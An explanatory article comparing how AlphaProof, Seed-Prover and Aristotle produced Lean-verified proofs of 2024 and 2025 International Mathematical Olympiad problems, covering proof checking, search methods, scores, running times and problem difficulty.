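# Aristotle, Seed-Prover and AlphaProof at the International Mathematical Olympiad: comparing the formally verified results

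## The contest, the proof checker and the three announcements

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly mathematics competition for pre-university students that began in 1959. Each participating country sends a team of up to six. AI researchers use it as a test because every problem requires a full written proof. Three companies have reported medal-level results on IMO problems with systems whose proofs a computer can check. Google DeepMind used AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 on the 2024 problems, while ByteDance used Seed-Prover and Harmonic used Aristotle on the 2025 problems. Most of these proofs are in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that checks each step of a proof written in it.

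### Six problems, 42 points

Contestants face six problems from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. They have four and a half hours on each of two days to work on three problems. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. Contestants sat the 2025 papers on 15 and 16 July on Australia's Sunshine Coast, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025).

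An incomplete solution can still earn points. Evan Chen, who graded at the 2024 and 2025 contests, describes the procedure in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, written under his blogging name, vEnhance (2025). Before the exam, the organizers write a marking scheme for each problem that sets how many points the usual kinds of partial progress earn. Official graders, called coordinators, and the leaders of each national team then review the students' scripts.

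Medals depend on how everyone else did. Myers (2026), in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*, quotes the regulation: medals may go to at most half the contestants unless two thirds of the jury agree to more, and gold, silver and bronze should stand roughly in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3. The jury sets the cutoffs afterwards to fit, and they move a good deal from year to year. The IMO's *Results* page gives these figures for the two contests that matter here:

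| Year | Contestants | Gold from | Silver from | Bronze from | Gold medals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 609 | 29 | 22 | 16 | 58 |
| 2025 | 630 | 35 | 28 | 19 | 72 |

A score of 28 was one point short of gold in 2024 and barely enough for silver in 2025. A score of 30 earned silver in 2025 but would have earned gold in 2024.

The 2025 gold cutoff of 35 points was also a very common score. Five complete solutions and no points on the sixth problem add up to 35, and all three of Britain's gold medallists scored this way. Only 26 students scored higher, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), so 46 of the 72 gold medallists scored exactly 35. If the cutoff had been one point higher, five perfect solutions would have earned a silver medal.

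### How Lean checks a proof

A proof in Lean begins with a formal statement, the claim written in Lean's own syntax. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the paper on AlphaProof, use a very small one as an illustration: if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. With its proof still missing, it can look like this:

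```lean
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  sorry
```

The first line is the formal statement. P and Q stand for any two propositions, `∧` means "and", and `→` means "implies". The word `sorry` is a placeholder for a proof that nobody has written yet. Lean lets it through with a warning, so that an author can work on one part of a long argument while other parts stand open. To finish the job, the author replaces `sorry` with tactics, commands that each advance the proof by a step:

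```lean
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro h
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

Lean tracks the proof state, which consists of the available facts and the goals left to prove. At the start there is one goal, the whole implication. The tactic `intro h` assumes the left-hand side, names it `h`, and leaves the goal `Q ∧ P`. Then `constructor` splits that goal into two, Q and P. The second half of `h` is a proof of Q, so `exact h.2` closes the first goal, and `exact h.1` closes the other. With no goals left, the proof is complete. If the proof had used `h.1` for both goals, Lean would have stopped at the first with an error, because `h.1` proves P, not Q.

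Each tactic is a small program that builds part of a proof term, a data structure holding the entire argument from axioms to conclusion. For this theorem, the term amounts to a function that takes a proof of "P and Q" and returns its two halves in the opposite order. Lean's kernel, a small trusted core, then checks that the finished term proves the formal statement, however the term was produced, so nobody has to trust the tactics. A faulty tactic or a wrong guess by a language model can waste computing time, but it cannot get a false theorem past a sound kernel.

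Olympiad proofs go through the same check but are much longer, and some of ByteDance's run to 4,000 lines. They also use Mathlib, a shared library of definitions, proved theorems and ready-made tactics, so nobody has to build the theory of prime numbers from scratch.

The placeholder `sorry` relies on an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can prove any statement, so a file containing `sorry` may compile without proving anything. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, which reveals any use of `sorryAx`. Hubert and colleagues ran such a check on every finished proof and allowed only the three axioms that Lean users commonly accept. The Harmonic team's technical report, *Aristotle* (2025), likewise counts a Lean problem as solved only if the proof has no gaps and no unsound axioms.

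The kernel also checks a proof only against the formal statement, not the English problem, so a valid proof of a bad translation may not solve the original problem. In miniF2F, a widely used collection of competition problems in formal language, Hubert and colleagues found statements that were false as written and others whose hypotheses contradicted one another. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover can get credit for proving a statement with contradictory hypotheses without doing any of the intended mathematics. Formalization, the translation of a problem into Lean, therefore has to be made accurate by other means. People translated by hand the contest problems that all three teams attempted in Lean.

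### Problems that ask for an answer, and problems with a diagram

Many olympiad problems have the form "determine all..." or "find the smallest...", and these do not translate directly into a theorem. Problem 3 of 2025 is about functions f from the positive integers to themselves that satisfy

b^a ≡ f(b)^f(a) (mod f(a))

for all positive integers a and b. It asks for the smallest real constant c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every such function and every n. A student has to discover that c is 4 and then prove it. In Lean there is nothing to prove until someone has named the number, because a theorem is a claim, and the claim here is that 4 is the smallest constant that works. Leaving the prover free to fill the blank with any valid expression would not help. It could write in "the smallest constant with this property", which is correct and tells nobody anything.

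When a problem asks for an answer, a candidate has to be proposed before it can be proved. A wrong candidate produces a false theorem, and a prover could search forever for its proof. Proving the theorem's negation rules the candidate out. In 2024, DeepMind had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model, generate 500 candidates for each problem that needed one, and AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers on Problem 1 but only 7% on Problem 6, the hardest of that year, which left far more candidates for the full proof search. ByteDance and Harmonic also used language models to propose answers before the proving began.

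Plane geometry raised a different difficulty because Lean users had trouble even stating the problems. When DeepMind was developing AlphaProof, Mathlib lacked many of the definitions used in school geometry, such as incircles and congruence, and Hubert and colleagues judged it impractical to write many olympiad questions in it. A contributor to the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2025) wrote in June that Mathlib had more of these definitions than a year earlier, though some problems might still need workarounds.

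All three teams sent geometry problems to a separate geometry engine. The engine takes a diagram described in its own small language and applies a fixed set of rules until it can derive nothing new. If this doesn't produce the desired conclusion, a language model suggests an extra point or line and the engine tries again. A proof found this way initially depends on the engine's rules, and Lean's kernel plays no part in the search. ByteDance's 2025 release shows the difference, with Lean files for four problems and a PDF for the geometry problem.

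### July 2024 to November 2025

Google DeepMind announced the first of the three results on 25 July 2024, in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together solved four of that year's six problems and earned 28 points, the top of the silver range. The AlphaProof paper, which gave a full account of the method, came out in *Nature* on 12 November 2025, after ByteDance and Harmonic had written their own reports. For AlphaProof, the ByteDance report cites DeepMind's announcement and the Harmonic report cites a recorded talk.

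ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, took part in the 2025 contest at the organizers' invitation. On 23 July 2025 its AI research team, ByteDance Seed (2025), announced that the IMO had certified Seed-Prover's score of 30 points, enough for a silver medal, for four complete solutions and part of a fifth. The system finished the fifth proof after the 18 July deadline.

That late proof has caused some confusion about Seed-Prover's result. *Seed-Prover* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the technical report that followed within days, gives the result in its abstract as five problems out of six, and a later table separates the fifth from the other four. Harmonic's researchers credited Seed-Prover with a gold-medal score, but its certified score is silver, and it needed extra time to reach five problems.

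In *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, published on 28 July 2025, the start-up Harmonic reported a gold-level performance. Its technical report, published in October, specifies that Aristotle produced correct formal solutions to five of the six problems. Five complete solutions at seven points each come to 35, exactly the gold cutoff. Harmonic stressed that its proofs needed no human checking, and it offered formal verification instead of a certified score like ByteDance's.

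### Gold medals in ordinary language

By the time ByteDance and Harmonic announced their results, two other systems had scored 35 points on the 2025 problems without using a formal language. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reported that OpenAI announced its result on 19 July. Its experimental general-purpose model worked through two sessions of four and a half hours without internet access or other tools, and three former IMO medallists graded the proofs. Two days later, Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced the same score for Google DeepMind in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Their model read the official problem text and wrote its proofs in English within the contest's time limit, and IMO coordinators marked them by the criteria they use for students.

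Experts check such a proof by reading it. According to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, a clean solution along expected lines can be checked quickly, but with a messy or unusual one the coordinators must work out whether the argument is valid at all and how many marks to deduct for a missing piece. The marking schemes are not public. Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems, argued in the Lean community's chat before the 2025 contest that a fair comparison with students would need those schemes, and hence the IMO's own coordinators. DeepMind's result meets that standard, but OpenAI's does not, although its graders were well qualified.

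Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, with no partial credit for a nearly correct one, so ByteDance's two points for its unfinished Problem 1 could only have come from human markers. But a formal proof leaves less for the reader to check. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, writes in *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, an opinion article in Scientific American, that a mathematician who receives a formal proof from a stranger need only understand the terms in the theorem's statement, while an ordinary proof might take hours of line-by-line study.

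Checking a proof, whether it is written in Lean or English, does not show how a system arrived at it. Riehl quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that the organization could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they used or whether people had helped.

The errors that Lean catches can be ordinary. In a draft for Problem 4 of 2025, Aristotle's informal reasoning used "decreasing sequence" to mean three different things: a sequence that falls at every step, one that never rises, and one that falls at some point. The key idea was sound, and a hurried reader might well have accepted the wording. But the draft could not be translated into Lean as written, and Aristotle repaired the argument while formalizing it.

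## How each system searches for a proof

Lean can check a system's work after every step or only once the proof is complete. AlphaProof and Aristotle are step-level provers. They write one tactic or a few, Lean applies them, and the search continues from the new proof state. Seed-Prover is a whole-proof prover, which writes a complete Lean file, reads the error messages and revises. Checking every step catches mistakes early, but the *Seed-Prover* report argues that such small steps get in the way of high-level reasoning. A whole-proof model can plan further ahead, but it may write hundreds of lines that depend on an early mistake. Neither method alone was enough for the hardest contest problems, so each team added a way to make progress on theorems its system could not yet prove.

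### AlphaProof

AlphaProof's search uses a neural network with 3 billion parameters. The network takes Lean's text description of the current proof state as input and produces a list of tactics to try next and an estimate of how many steps remain in the proof. DeepMind adapted the search from AlphaZero, its earlier program for chess, shogi and Go.

During training, every tactic earns a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits a goal into several, only the longest branch counts towards the score. The proof of `swap` in the previous section uses four tactics but scores −3, for `intro h`, `constructor` and one of the two `exact` lines. Hubert and colleagues considered counting every tactic but chose the longest branch because it encourages the system to split a goal into parts of similar difficulty.

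The search builds a tree in which each node is a proof state and each branch is a tactic. It starts at the original statement and works its way down, choosing at each state s the tactic a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a | s) · √N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1)

The search scores each tactic a at state s with a formula that combines Q(s, a) with a term that encourages exploration. Q(s, a) is high when the proof looks nearly finished. It equals 1 when one step remains and shrinks by a constant factor for each further step. In the exploration term, π(a | s) is the probability that the network gives the tactic, N(s, a) is how often the search has already tried it, N(s) is the total for all tactics at that state, and c(s) sets how much exploration counts. A temperature setting also sharpens or flattens the network's probabilities. The search therefore begins with the tactics the network rates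 most probable and turns to others if those lead nowhere.

When the search reaches a state it has not explored, the network generates new tactics and Lean runs them. The search discards the tactics that fail, merges those that lead to the same state, and uses the network's new estimate to update every state along the path. It also samples more tactics at states it visits often, because a tactic can be almost any piece of text and the first batch may miss the right one.

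A proof state is an OR node because it needs only one tactic that works. If a tactic produces several goals, the tree gets an AND node, because every goal needs a proof. At an AND node, the search replaces Q with 1 − Q, which directs it to the goal that looks hardest. AlphaProof has no opponent, so it never has to commit to a step. It keeps one tree for the whole attempt and can return to any line it left earlier.

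The network first trained on general code and mathematics and on about 300,000 examples of tactics from Mathlib. It then needed far more practice problems than people had written in Lean, so a version of Gemini translated roughly a million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements, often producing several versions of the same problem. Many of the translations were wrong. In a test on 50 IMO problems, the final translator got 60% right on its first try. These errors mattered little for training, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement and learn from the result.

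AlphaProof practised most on problems it solved only some of the time, and it got a larger search budget after failures. Its network learned only from proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted. This training took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one day of computing on one of Google's AI chips), and producing the formal statements took about 100,000 more.

The network learns only from successes, so it learns nothing from a very hard problem if every attempt fails. For such problems, DeepMind used test-time reinforcement learning, which trains the network on variants of the target problem. Gemini writes simpler versions, generalizations, possible lemmas and analogous problems, guided by examples from a collection of 791 problem–variant pairs. If the problem is about all functions with some property, a variant might add the assumption that the function is increasing. A separate program makes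 systematic changes to the hypotheses and the goal. The most promising variants become starting points for more, over as many as 15 rounds, until the set contains hundreds of thousands.

AlphaProof then repeats its main training process on the variants and the target together. Proofs of the easier variants improve the network, which keeps trying the target until it finds a proof or runs out of time. This process produced all three of AlphaProof's 2024 solutions, each in two to three days. On DeepMind's set of past IMO problems, it raised the success rate from 44% to 58%, using about a thousand times as much computing per problem as the longest ordinary search.

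### Seed-Prover

Seed-Prover writes a whole Lean file, but ByteDance trained it to divide the file into lemmas. It states and proves the lemmas first and then uses them to prove the main theorem. Written this way, the `swap` example might look like this:

```lean
lemma right_half (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q := h.2

lemma left_half (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : P := h.1

theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
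  intro h
  exact ⟨right_half P Q h, left_half P Q h⟩
```

Lean can check each lemma separately, so if `left_half` contained an error, Seed-Prover could keep `right_half` and rewrite only the rest. It can also combine lemmas from different attempts at the same problem.

In training, the model earned a reward of 1 for a proof that Lean accepted and 0 otherwise, with a penalty if it skipped the lemmas. Its prompts contained random mixtures of hints, proved lemmas, failed attempts, summaries and Lean error messages, which taught it to use the material it would receive while working on a hard problem. When a training problem was too difficult, ByteDance generated easier variants of it. AlphaProof uses variants similarly, but generates them for the contest problem itself.

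ByteDance runs Seed-Prover in three settings. In the light setting, the model makes 8 to 16 separate attempts and revises each one up to 8 to 16 times, for a total of 64 to 256 drafts. It uses Lean's error messages and its own summaries of earlier work to revise. Some revisions fix only syntax, while others change the whole approach. Seed-Prover proved Problem 2 of the 2022 IMO in the light setting, but without revision, proving it took up to 8,192 independent attempts.

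The medium setting adds an inner loop, which takes the difficult lemmas that the outer loop failed to prove and gives each one eight attempts with up to eight revisions. Meanwhile, the outer loop continues to revise the main proof and can use a lemma as soon as the inner loop proves it. According to ByteDance Seed, the process takes hours to days and often produces proofs of more than 1,000 lines.

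Both of these settings rely on the model having a reasonable plan for the proof. The heavy setting is for problems where it doesn't. Before trying to prove the theorem, the system proposes about 5,000 conjectures about the problem, in batches of 10 to 50. If the problem concerns an unknown function, it might conjecture that the function is injective, increasing or periodic. The system tries to prove or disprove every conjecture in the light setting and adds the proved ones to a lemma pool, which it uses to suggest further conjectures. If each of the first 5,000 conjectures used all the drafts the light setting allows, the total would be between 320,000 and 1.28 million drafts.

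After several days the pool holds a few thousand facts. Seed-Prover removes lemmas that are irrelevant or have very short proofs. It ranks the rest partly by how rarely its attempts to prove them succeeded, because ByteDance found that the hard ones were often crucial to the final argument. Seed-Prover then uses a few hundred of the highest-ranked lemmas in another attempt at the main theorem on the medium setting. Three of ByteDance's four Lean proofs from 2025 needed this process, including the one it finished late.

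Seed-Prover makes progress on a problem by collecting lemmas, summaries and error messages and putting them in the model's prompt. AlphaProof's network changes as it works on the target problem, but the *Seed-Prover* report describes no changes to its model's weights during this process.

### Aristotle

Like AlphaProof, Aristotle searches through possible tactics, but its model is much larger, with more than 200 billion parameters. The model can reason in ordinary language before each step, and it adjusts the amount of reasoning to the step. It also writes comments among the tactics, which it can use later in the proof. Harmonic had to enforce these comments early in training, but the model kept writing them after training began to reward only successful proofs. AlphaProof's network receives only the current proof state, while Aristotle's model also receives the earlier steps and, when one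 is available, an informal proof. Harmonic found that including the earlier steps kept the search from looping.

Aristotle uses Monte Carlo graph search. Two different sequences of tactics can lead to the same proof state, and Aristotle treats the matching results as one state so that it does not have to solve the same goal twice. This makes the search a graph rather than a tree.

The search keeps an estimate of the chance of success for every possible action and every open goal, with a range of uncertainty around each estimate. It chooses the action whose range has the highest upper end. If that action creates several goals, the search works first on the goal whose range has the lowest lower end. A proof by induction, for example, requires a base case, which is usually easy, and an induction step. The search starts with the induction step because time spent on the base case is wasted if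 the induction step turns out to be unprovable. The search can also try to prove a goal's negation, and it drops the goal if it proves the negation.

Aristotle can solve some olympiad problems with this search alone. For harder ones, an outer loop breaks the problem into smaller pieces:

1. The model writes an informal proof.
2. It reorganizes the proof into a sequence of lemmas, each with a very short proof.
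3. It translates the statements of the lemmas into Lean and corrects any that produce error messages.
4. The search tries to prove the lemmas and then the main theorem.
5. If the theorem remains unproved, the model receives the list with each lemma marked as proved or unproved. It keeps the proved lemmas, writes new ones and starts the next round.

An attempt may fail because its strategy is wrong or because the lemmas are too large for the search. The instructions for the next round tell the model to consider both possibilities. The lemmas can introduce concepts that do not appear in the problem. For Problem 3 of 2025, about functions and the constant 4, Aristotle defined the set of primes p with f(p) > 1 and used it in several lemmas. At the IMO, Harmonic ran many copies of this loop in parallel and took some of them through several rounds.

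Aristotle also updates its weights while it works on a problem. It attempts the main theorem and the lemmas, trains on records of those searches, and tries again with the updated model. AlphaProof instead trains on variants of the problem that Gemini writes. Aristotle's lemmas play much the same role as those variants, since they are related to the target and usually easier to prove. Training on them also lets one attempt benefit from another, even when the two follow different proof plans. Harmonic found that with this training Aristotle solved problems that the original model could not solve with the same search budget, but the *Aristotle* report describes the improvement only in general terms.

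### How Aristotle repaired its proof of Problem 4

Problem 4 of 2025 is about an infinite sequence of positive integers. Each term has at least three proper divisors (divisors smaller than the number itself), and the next term is the sum of the three largest. The task is to find every possible first term. Starting from 72, the next term is 36 + 24 + 18 = 78. The three largest proper divisors of 78 are 39, 26 and 13, which add up to 78, so every later term is 78. Starting from 100 gives 95 and then 25, where the sequence ends because 25 has only two proper divisors.

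Aristotle's informal draft considered a case in which one term is smaller than the term before it. It concluded that the sequence "becomes strictly decreasing" and that this is possible only if the sequence eventually becomes constant. But a strictly decreasing sequence never becomes constant. The three meanings of "decreasing" that the draft had confused look different when written in Lean:

```lean
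∃ n, a (n + 1) < a n    -- the sequence falls at least once
∀ n, a (n + 1) ≤ a n    -- the sequence never rises
∀ n, a (n + 1) < a n    -- the sequence falls at every step
```

The draft started from a single fall in a sequence of positive integers, called it a strict decrease, and concluded that the sequence must eventually become constant. That conclusion holds for a sequence that never rises, but a single fall does not determine what happens later. A strict decrease means a fall at every step, which cannot go on forever in the positive integers.

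The usual solution uses divisibility by 6 to supply the missing reason why one fall must lead to another. If a term is not divisible by 6, the next term is smaller and also not divisible by 6. The sequence would then fall forever, which is impossible for positive integers, so every term must be divisible by 6.

Lean requires a proof that one decrease leads to a continuing decrease, so Aristotle had to supply this missing step during formalization. The comments in the final Lean file follow the corrected argument, so they also give a sound explanation in English.

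### The geometry engines

A faster geometry engine can test more of the extra points that its language model suggests, so all three teams wrote the core of their engines in C++. AlphaGeometry 2's engine is more than 300 times as fast as the original AlphaGeometry's, according to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025). AlphaGeometry 2 runs several kinds of search in parallel, some deep and some wide, and they share the facts they prove. Its language model is also given what the engine could deduce if the goal were true. ByteDance's Seed-Geometry uses one kind of search, and its model is not given the goal, which ByteDance found made training and solving easier to manage. Seed-Geometry's training problems draw on statistics from more than 20 years of olympiads, while AlphaGeometry 2's start from random diagrams. Harmonic's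 engine, Yuclid, can work with equations between squared lengths, which makes the Pythagorean theorem easy to express. According to Harmonic's *Introducing Yuclid+Newclid 3.0*, Aristotle learned from synthetic data to suggest the extra points.

Simple methods of choosing which points to add may be enough if the engine is good. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), a system that added points at random solved 25 of 30 past IMO problems, about as many as the original AlphaGeometry. With better rules for choosing the points, it solved 28.

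### What Seed-Prover and Aristotle have in common

According to Harmonic, Aristotle and Seed-Prover both use separate geometry engines, combine informal reasoning with feedback from Lean, break problems into lemmas, and reuse the lemmas they have proved. Harmonic considers the most fundamental difference to be that Seed-Prover writes and revises whole proofs, while Aristotle builds them one step at a time. Harmonic also notes that the lead on other theorem-proving benchmarks had moved back and forth between these two approaches over the previous two years.

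The systems also find their lemmas differently. Harmonic traces its method to the earlier system Draft, Sketch, and Prove, which starts with an informal proof and fills in the details formally. ByteDance contrasts its heavy setting with that system, because drafting a proof assumes that the model can already solve the problem informally. Seed-Prover can make conjectures without a plan, which helps when the model does not know how to begin, but it must then test thousands of statements that may be useless.

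Both systems produce long proofs. In *Harmonic*, a discussion among Lean users started by Meiburg (2025), one contributor counted 96,000 characters in Aristotle's solution to Problem 1, compared with 47,000 in the longest IMO solution they found in an existing collection. Joseph Myers pointed out that reviewers had shortened the human solutions and that their authors could move useful lemmas into Mathlib, while an AI system has to include everything in its own file. He also found the new proofs much more readable than AlphaProof's from 2024. AlphaProof's training rewarded proofs with few steps, which are not necessarily easy to follow.

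ByteDance's next system is closer to Aristotle's design. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) argues that step-level provers interact with Lean too often and whole-proof provers too rarely, so its prover submits one lemma at a time. For hard problems, one model writes a proof in ordinary language, another turns it into a list of Lean lemmas, and the prover tries to prove or disprove each one. The system breaks down lemmas that are too hard in the same way, and revises the list if a lemma is false. ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025) reports that the system proved the first five problems of the 2025 Olympiad within 16.5 hours.

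## Which problems were solved, and how long it took

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2 took the geometry problem in 2024, and AlphaProof took the other five.

| Problem, 2024 | Subject | System | Result | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof | Solved | 2–3 days |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof | Solved | 2–3 days |
| 3 | Combinatorics | AlphaProof | Unsolved | – |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | Solved | 19 seconds |
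| 5 | Combinatorics | AlphaProof | Unsolved | – |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof | Solved | 2–3 days |

In 2025, Seed-Prover and Aristotle solved the same five problems, though Seed-Prover finished one of them after the deadline.

| Problem, 2025 | Subject | Seed-Prover | Aristotle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics | Solved late, after four more days | Solved, no time given |
| 2 | Geometry | Solved in 2 seconds | Solved, no time given |
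| 3 | Number theory | Solved in three days | Solved, no time given |
| 4 | Number theory | Solved in three days | Solved, no time given |
| 5 | Combinatorics and algebra | Solved within a day | Solved, no time given |
| 6 | Combinatorics | Unsolved | Unsolved |

ByteDance's certified 30 points include two for the unfinished Problem 1.

### What the times measure

Both geometry times start when the engine receives a problem description that people have written for it. The *Seed-Prover* report specifies this for its 2 seconds, and Google DeepMind's 2024 announcement specifies it for AlphaGeometry 2's 19 seconds. DeepMind also said less precisely, in a summary quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that one problem took minutes and the others took up to three days. The problem solved in minutes must have been the geometry problem, because AlphaProof needed days for each of the three it solved.

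AlphaProof spent at least five times as long on a single problem as the nine hours a student has for all six. Seed-Prover ran its medium and heavy settings in parallel on Problems 1, 3, 4 and 5. Problem 4 became available on 16 July, so three days of work on it would have taken Seed-Prover almost exactly to the deadline on 18 July.

Elapsed time is also a poor guide to how much computation a system used, because a company can finish sooner by using more machines. Fifty TPU-days could mean one day on 50 chips or 50 days on one chip. Hubert and colleagues report budgets of 50 and 500 TPU-days per problem, but these are averages from tests on large collections of older problems, and they do not show how many chips AlphaProof used on the 2024 contest. The *Seed-Prover* report does not describe its system's hardware. AlphaProof's two to three days could therefore have involved much more or much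 less computation than Seed-Prover's three.

### Aristotle's running time

The *Aristotle* report, including its appendices, gives no running time for any problem. Running times are also missing from Harmonic's *How Aristotle Achieved its IMO Gold Medal-Level Performance*, the page that introduced the report, and from The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content* (2025), which covered the July announcement.

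On 31 July 2025, in the online discussion that Meiburg had started, Emily Riehl asked Harmonic how long one system had taken to propose the answers and how long Aristotle had then taken to prove them. Harmonic's chief executive, Tudor Achim, had already replied to several other questions there. A week later he answered one about the product's release, but the archived discussion contains no answer to Riehl.

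The contest took place on 15 and 16 July, and Harmonic announced its results on 28 July. These dates imply that Aristotle had at most about 13 days for the first three problems and 12 for the others, though Harmonic did not give these figures. It may have needed far less time, since Joseph Myers thanked Harmonic for waiting a reasonable time after the contest before making its announcement.

Without a running time, it is impossible to tell which system was faster. ByteDance announced its fifth proof on 23 July, five days before Harmonic announced any. Aristotle may have finished all five proofs by 18 July, when Seed-Prover had four, or it may have finished after Seed-Prover.

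### Problem 1 of 2025

After reaching a silver medal score, Seed-Prover solved one more problem, for a total of five. That problem was the easiest on the paper for students. Take a whole number n of at least 3, and consider the points (a, b) whose coordinates are positive whole numbers with a + b ≤ n + 1. They form a triangle with n points along each side. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to the x-axis, the y-axis or the line x + y = 0. The problem asks how many lines can be sunny if n different lines cover all the points. The answer is 0, 1 or 3, whatever the value of n.

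The usual solution reduces every case to n = 3:

1. The outline of the triangle contains 3n − 3 points.
2. A line that does not run along a side meets the outline in at most two points, so n such lines cover at most 2n of them.
3. If n is 4 or more, 2n is less than 3n − 3, so at least one line must run along a side. That line is not sunny.
4. Removing this line and its points leaves n − 1 lines covering a smaller triangle, with the same number of sunny lines as before.
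5. Repeating the step leads down to n = 3, which is small enough to check by hand.

The second step is obvious from a drawing, but the *Aristotle* report describes the fact behind it as cumbersome to state and justify in Lean. Aristotle found a proof that is more algebraic than most human proofs and uses derangements, which are rearrangements that leave nothing in its original place.

To see how derangements can arise, suppose that all n lines are sunny. Each line then crosses the triangle's left side, x = 1, exactly once. Since the n lines must cover the n points on that side, each line passes through exactly one of them. The same is true of the bottom side, y = 1, so each line pairs a point (1, i) on the left with a point (j, 1) on the bottom. Apart from the line through the shared corner (1, 1), no line can have i = j, because the line through (1, i) and (i, 1) is parallel to x + y = 0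 and so is not sunny. The pairing is therefore a derangement of the numbers from 2 to n. According to the Harmonic team, Aristotle found an explicit counterexample by looking at points up to n = 5, which ruled out the construction for all larger n.

Lean is probably not the only reason for the algebra. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models wrote their 2025 proofs in English. *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, points out that these models also needed paragraphs of algebra for the reduction that a person can explain in a sentence. Epoch AI suggests that the models lack the spatial intuition to see that removing a side leaves a similar triangle. It also notes that none of the publicly available models solved the problem when MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, tested them on it.

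According to ByteDance Seed, Seed-Prover had the correct construction by the deadline but not the full proof. Completing the proof took four more days and 4,000 lines of Lean. If finished in time, it would have earned another five points, enough for gold. Seed-Prover proved Problem 5, which is harder for students, within a day. Its proof of that problem differed from the published human solutions.

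### Why four problems in 2024 and five in 2025 are not on one scale

Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates olympiad problems by their difficulty for students. His ratings for the six problems of 2025 are 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50. He rates Problem 6 of 2024, which AlphaProof solved, at 40, and only five contestants solved it. The problems that Seed-Prover and Aristotle solved in 2025 were all rated 25 or lower, so they were much easier for people than the hardest one AlphaProof solved in 2024.

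An IMO normally has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but the 2025 exam had five problems rated 25 or lower for difficulty and one rated 50. Epoch AI found only one other contest since 2000 with at least five problems rated 25 or lower, and only two other problems rated 50. Because no 2025 problem was rated between 25 and 50, the results could not show whether a system had caught up with AlphaProof. Epoch AI calls this bad luck for Harmonic, which cannot claim to have solved an unseen IMO problem harder than those AlphaProof solved.

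Seed-Prover was in the same position, although it has proved Problem 2 of 2017, which is rated 40, using its heavy setting. That is weaker evidence than proving a new contest problem because solutions had been public for years. Seed-Prover has also proved Problem 1 of 2024, one of the three that AlphaProof solved, but that problem is rated only 5.

The *Seed-Prover* report cautions that Chen's ratings may not match the difficulty of a proof in Lean. Problem 1 of 2025 is a good example, and so are some problems from the AMC, a contest for American school students. The AMC problems are fairly simple in ordinary language but were among the hardest Seed-Prover solved in miniF2F, partly because counting the roots of a polynomial takes a lot of work in Lean.

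A problem's subject may predict failure better. All three problems the systems failed to solve in the two contests were in combinatorics. Problem 6 of 2025 was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that each row and column has exactly one uncovered square. Leaving the diagonal uncovered and filling the rest of each row with strips takes 4,048 tiles, 2,024 on each side of the diagonal. Far fewer tiles are enough, but finding the minimum is hard, and it is even harder to prove that no smaller number works. Epoch AI infers from the scores that no language model even found the right number.

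Harmonic's co-founder Vlad Tenev discussed the failure in *Mathematical Superintelligence*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. He said the problem needs a kind of spatial reasoning that is hard to express formally. He also said Harmonic had run Aristotle on it "quite a bit" and seen "signs of life", but he did not describe any partial result.

### Scores on older problems

Larger sets of problems reduce the role of luck. Google DeepMind and ByteDance have both published scores on past IMO problems, and both also used PutnamBench, a set of problems from the undergraduate Putnam competition, written in Lean. The table gives each system's best published result and the number of problems in each set.

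| Test | AlphaProof | Seed-Prover |
|---|---|---|
| Past IMO problems, all | 58.3% of 258 | 78.1% of 155 |
| Past IMO, algebra | 72.6% of 107 | 84.7% of 85 |
| Past IMO, number theory | 75.7% of 74 | 76.4% of 55 |
| Past IMO, combinatorics | 20.3% of 77 | 50% of 14 |
| PutnamBench | 56.1% of 189 | 50.4% of 657 |

Seed-Prover's lead of 20 percentage points on past IMO problems is partly due to the choice of problems. DeepMind's set includes every past IMO problem outside geometry, and 30% of it is combinatorics. ByteDance took most of its problems from existing collections of Lean statements, and only 9% of its set is combinatorics. If AlphaProof kept its success rate in each subject but faced ByteDance's mix of subjects, it would score an estimated 69%, which would close roughly half of the gap. The two systems are almost level in number theory. Seed-Prover solved 50% of the combinatorics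 problems in ByteDance's set, but there were only 14. It solved 30 of the 100 combinatorics problems in another collection, CombiBench.

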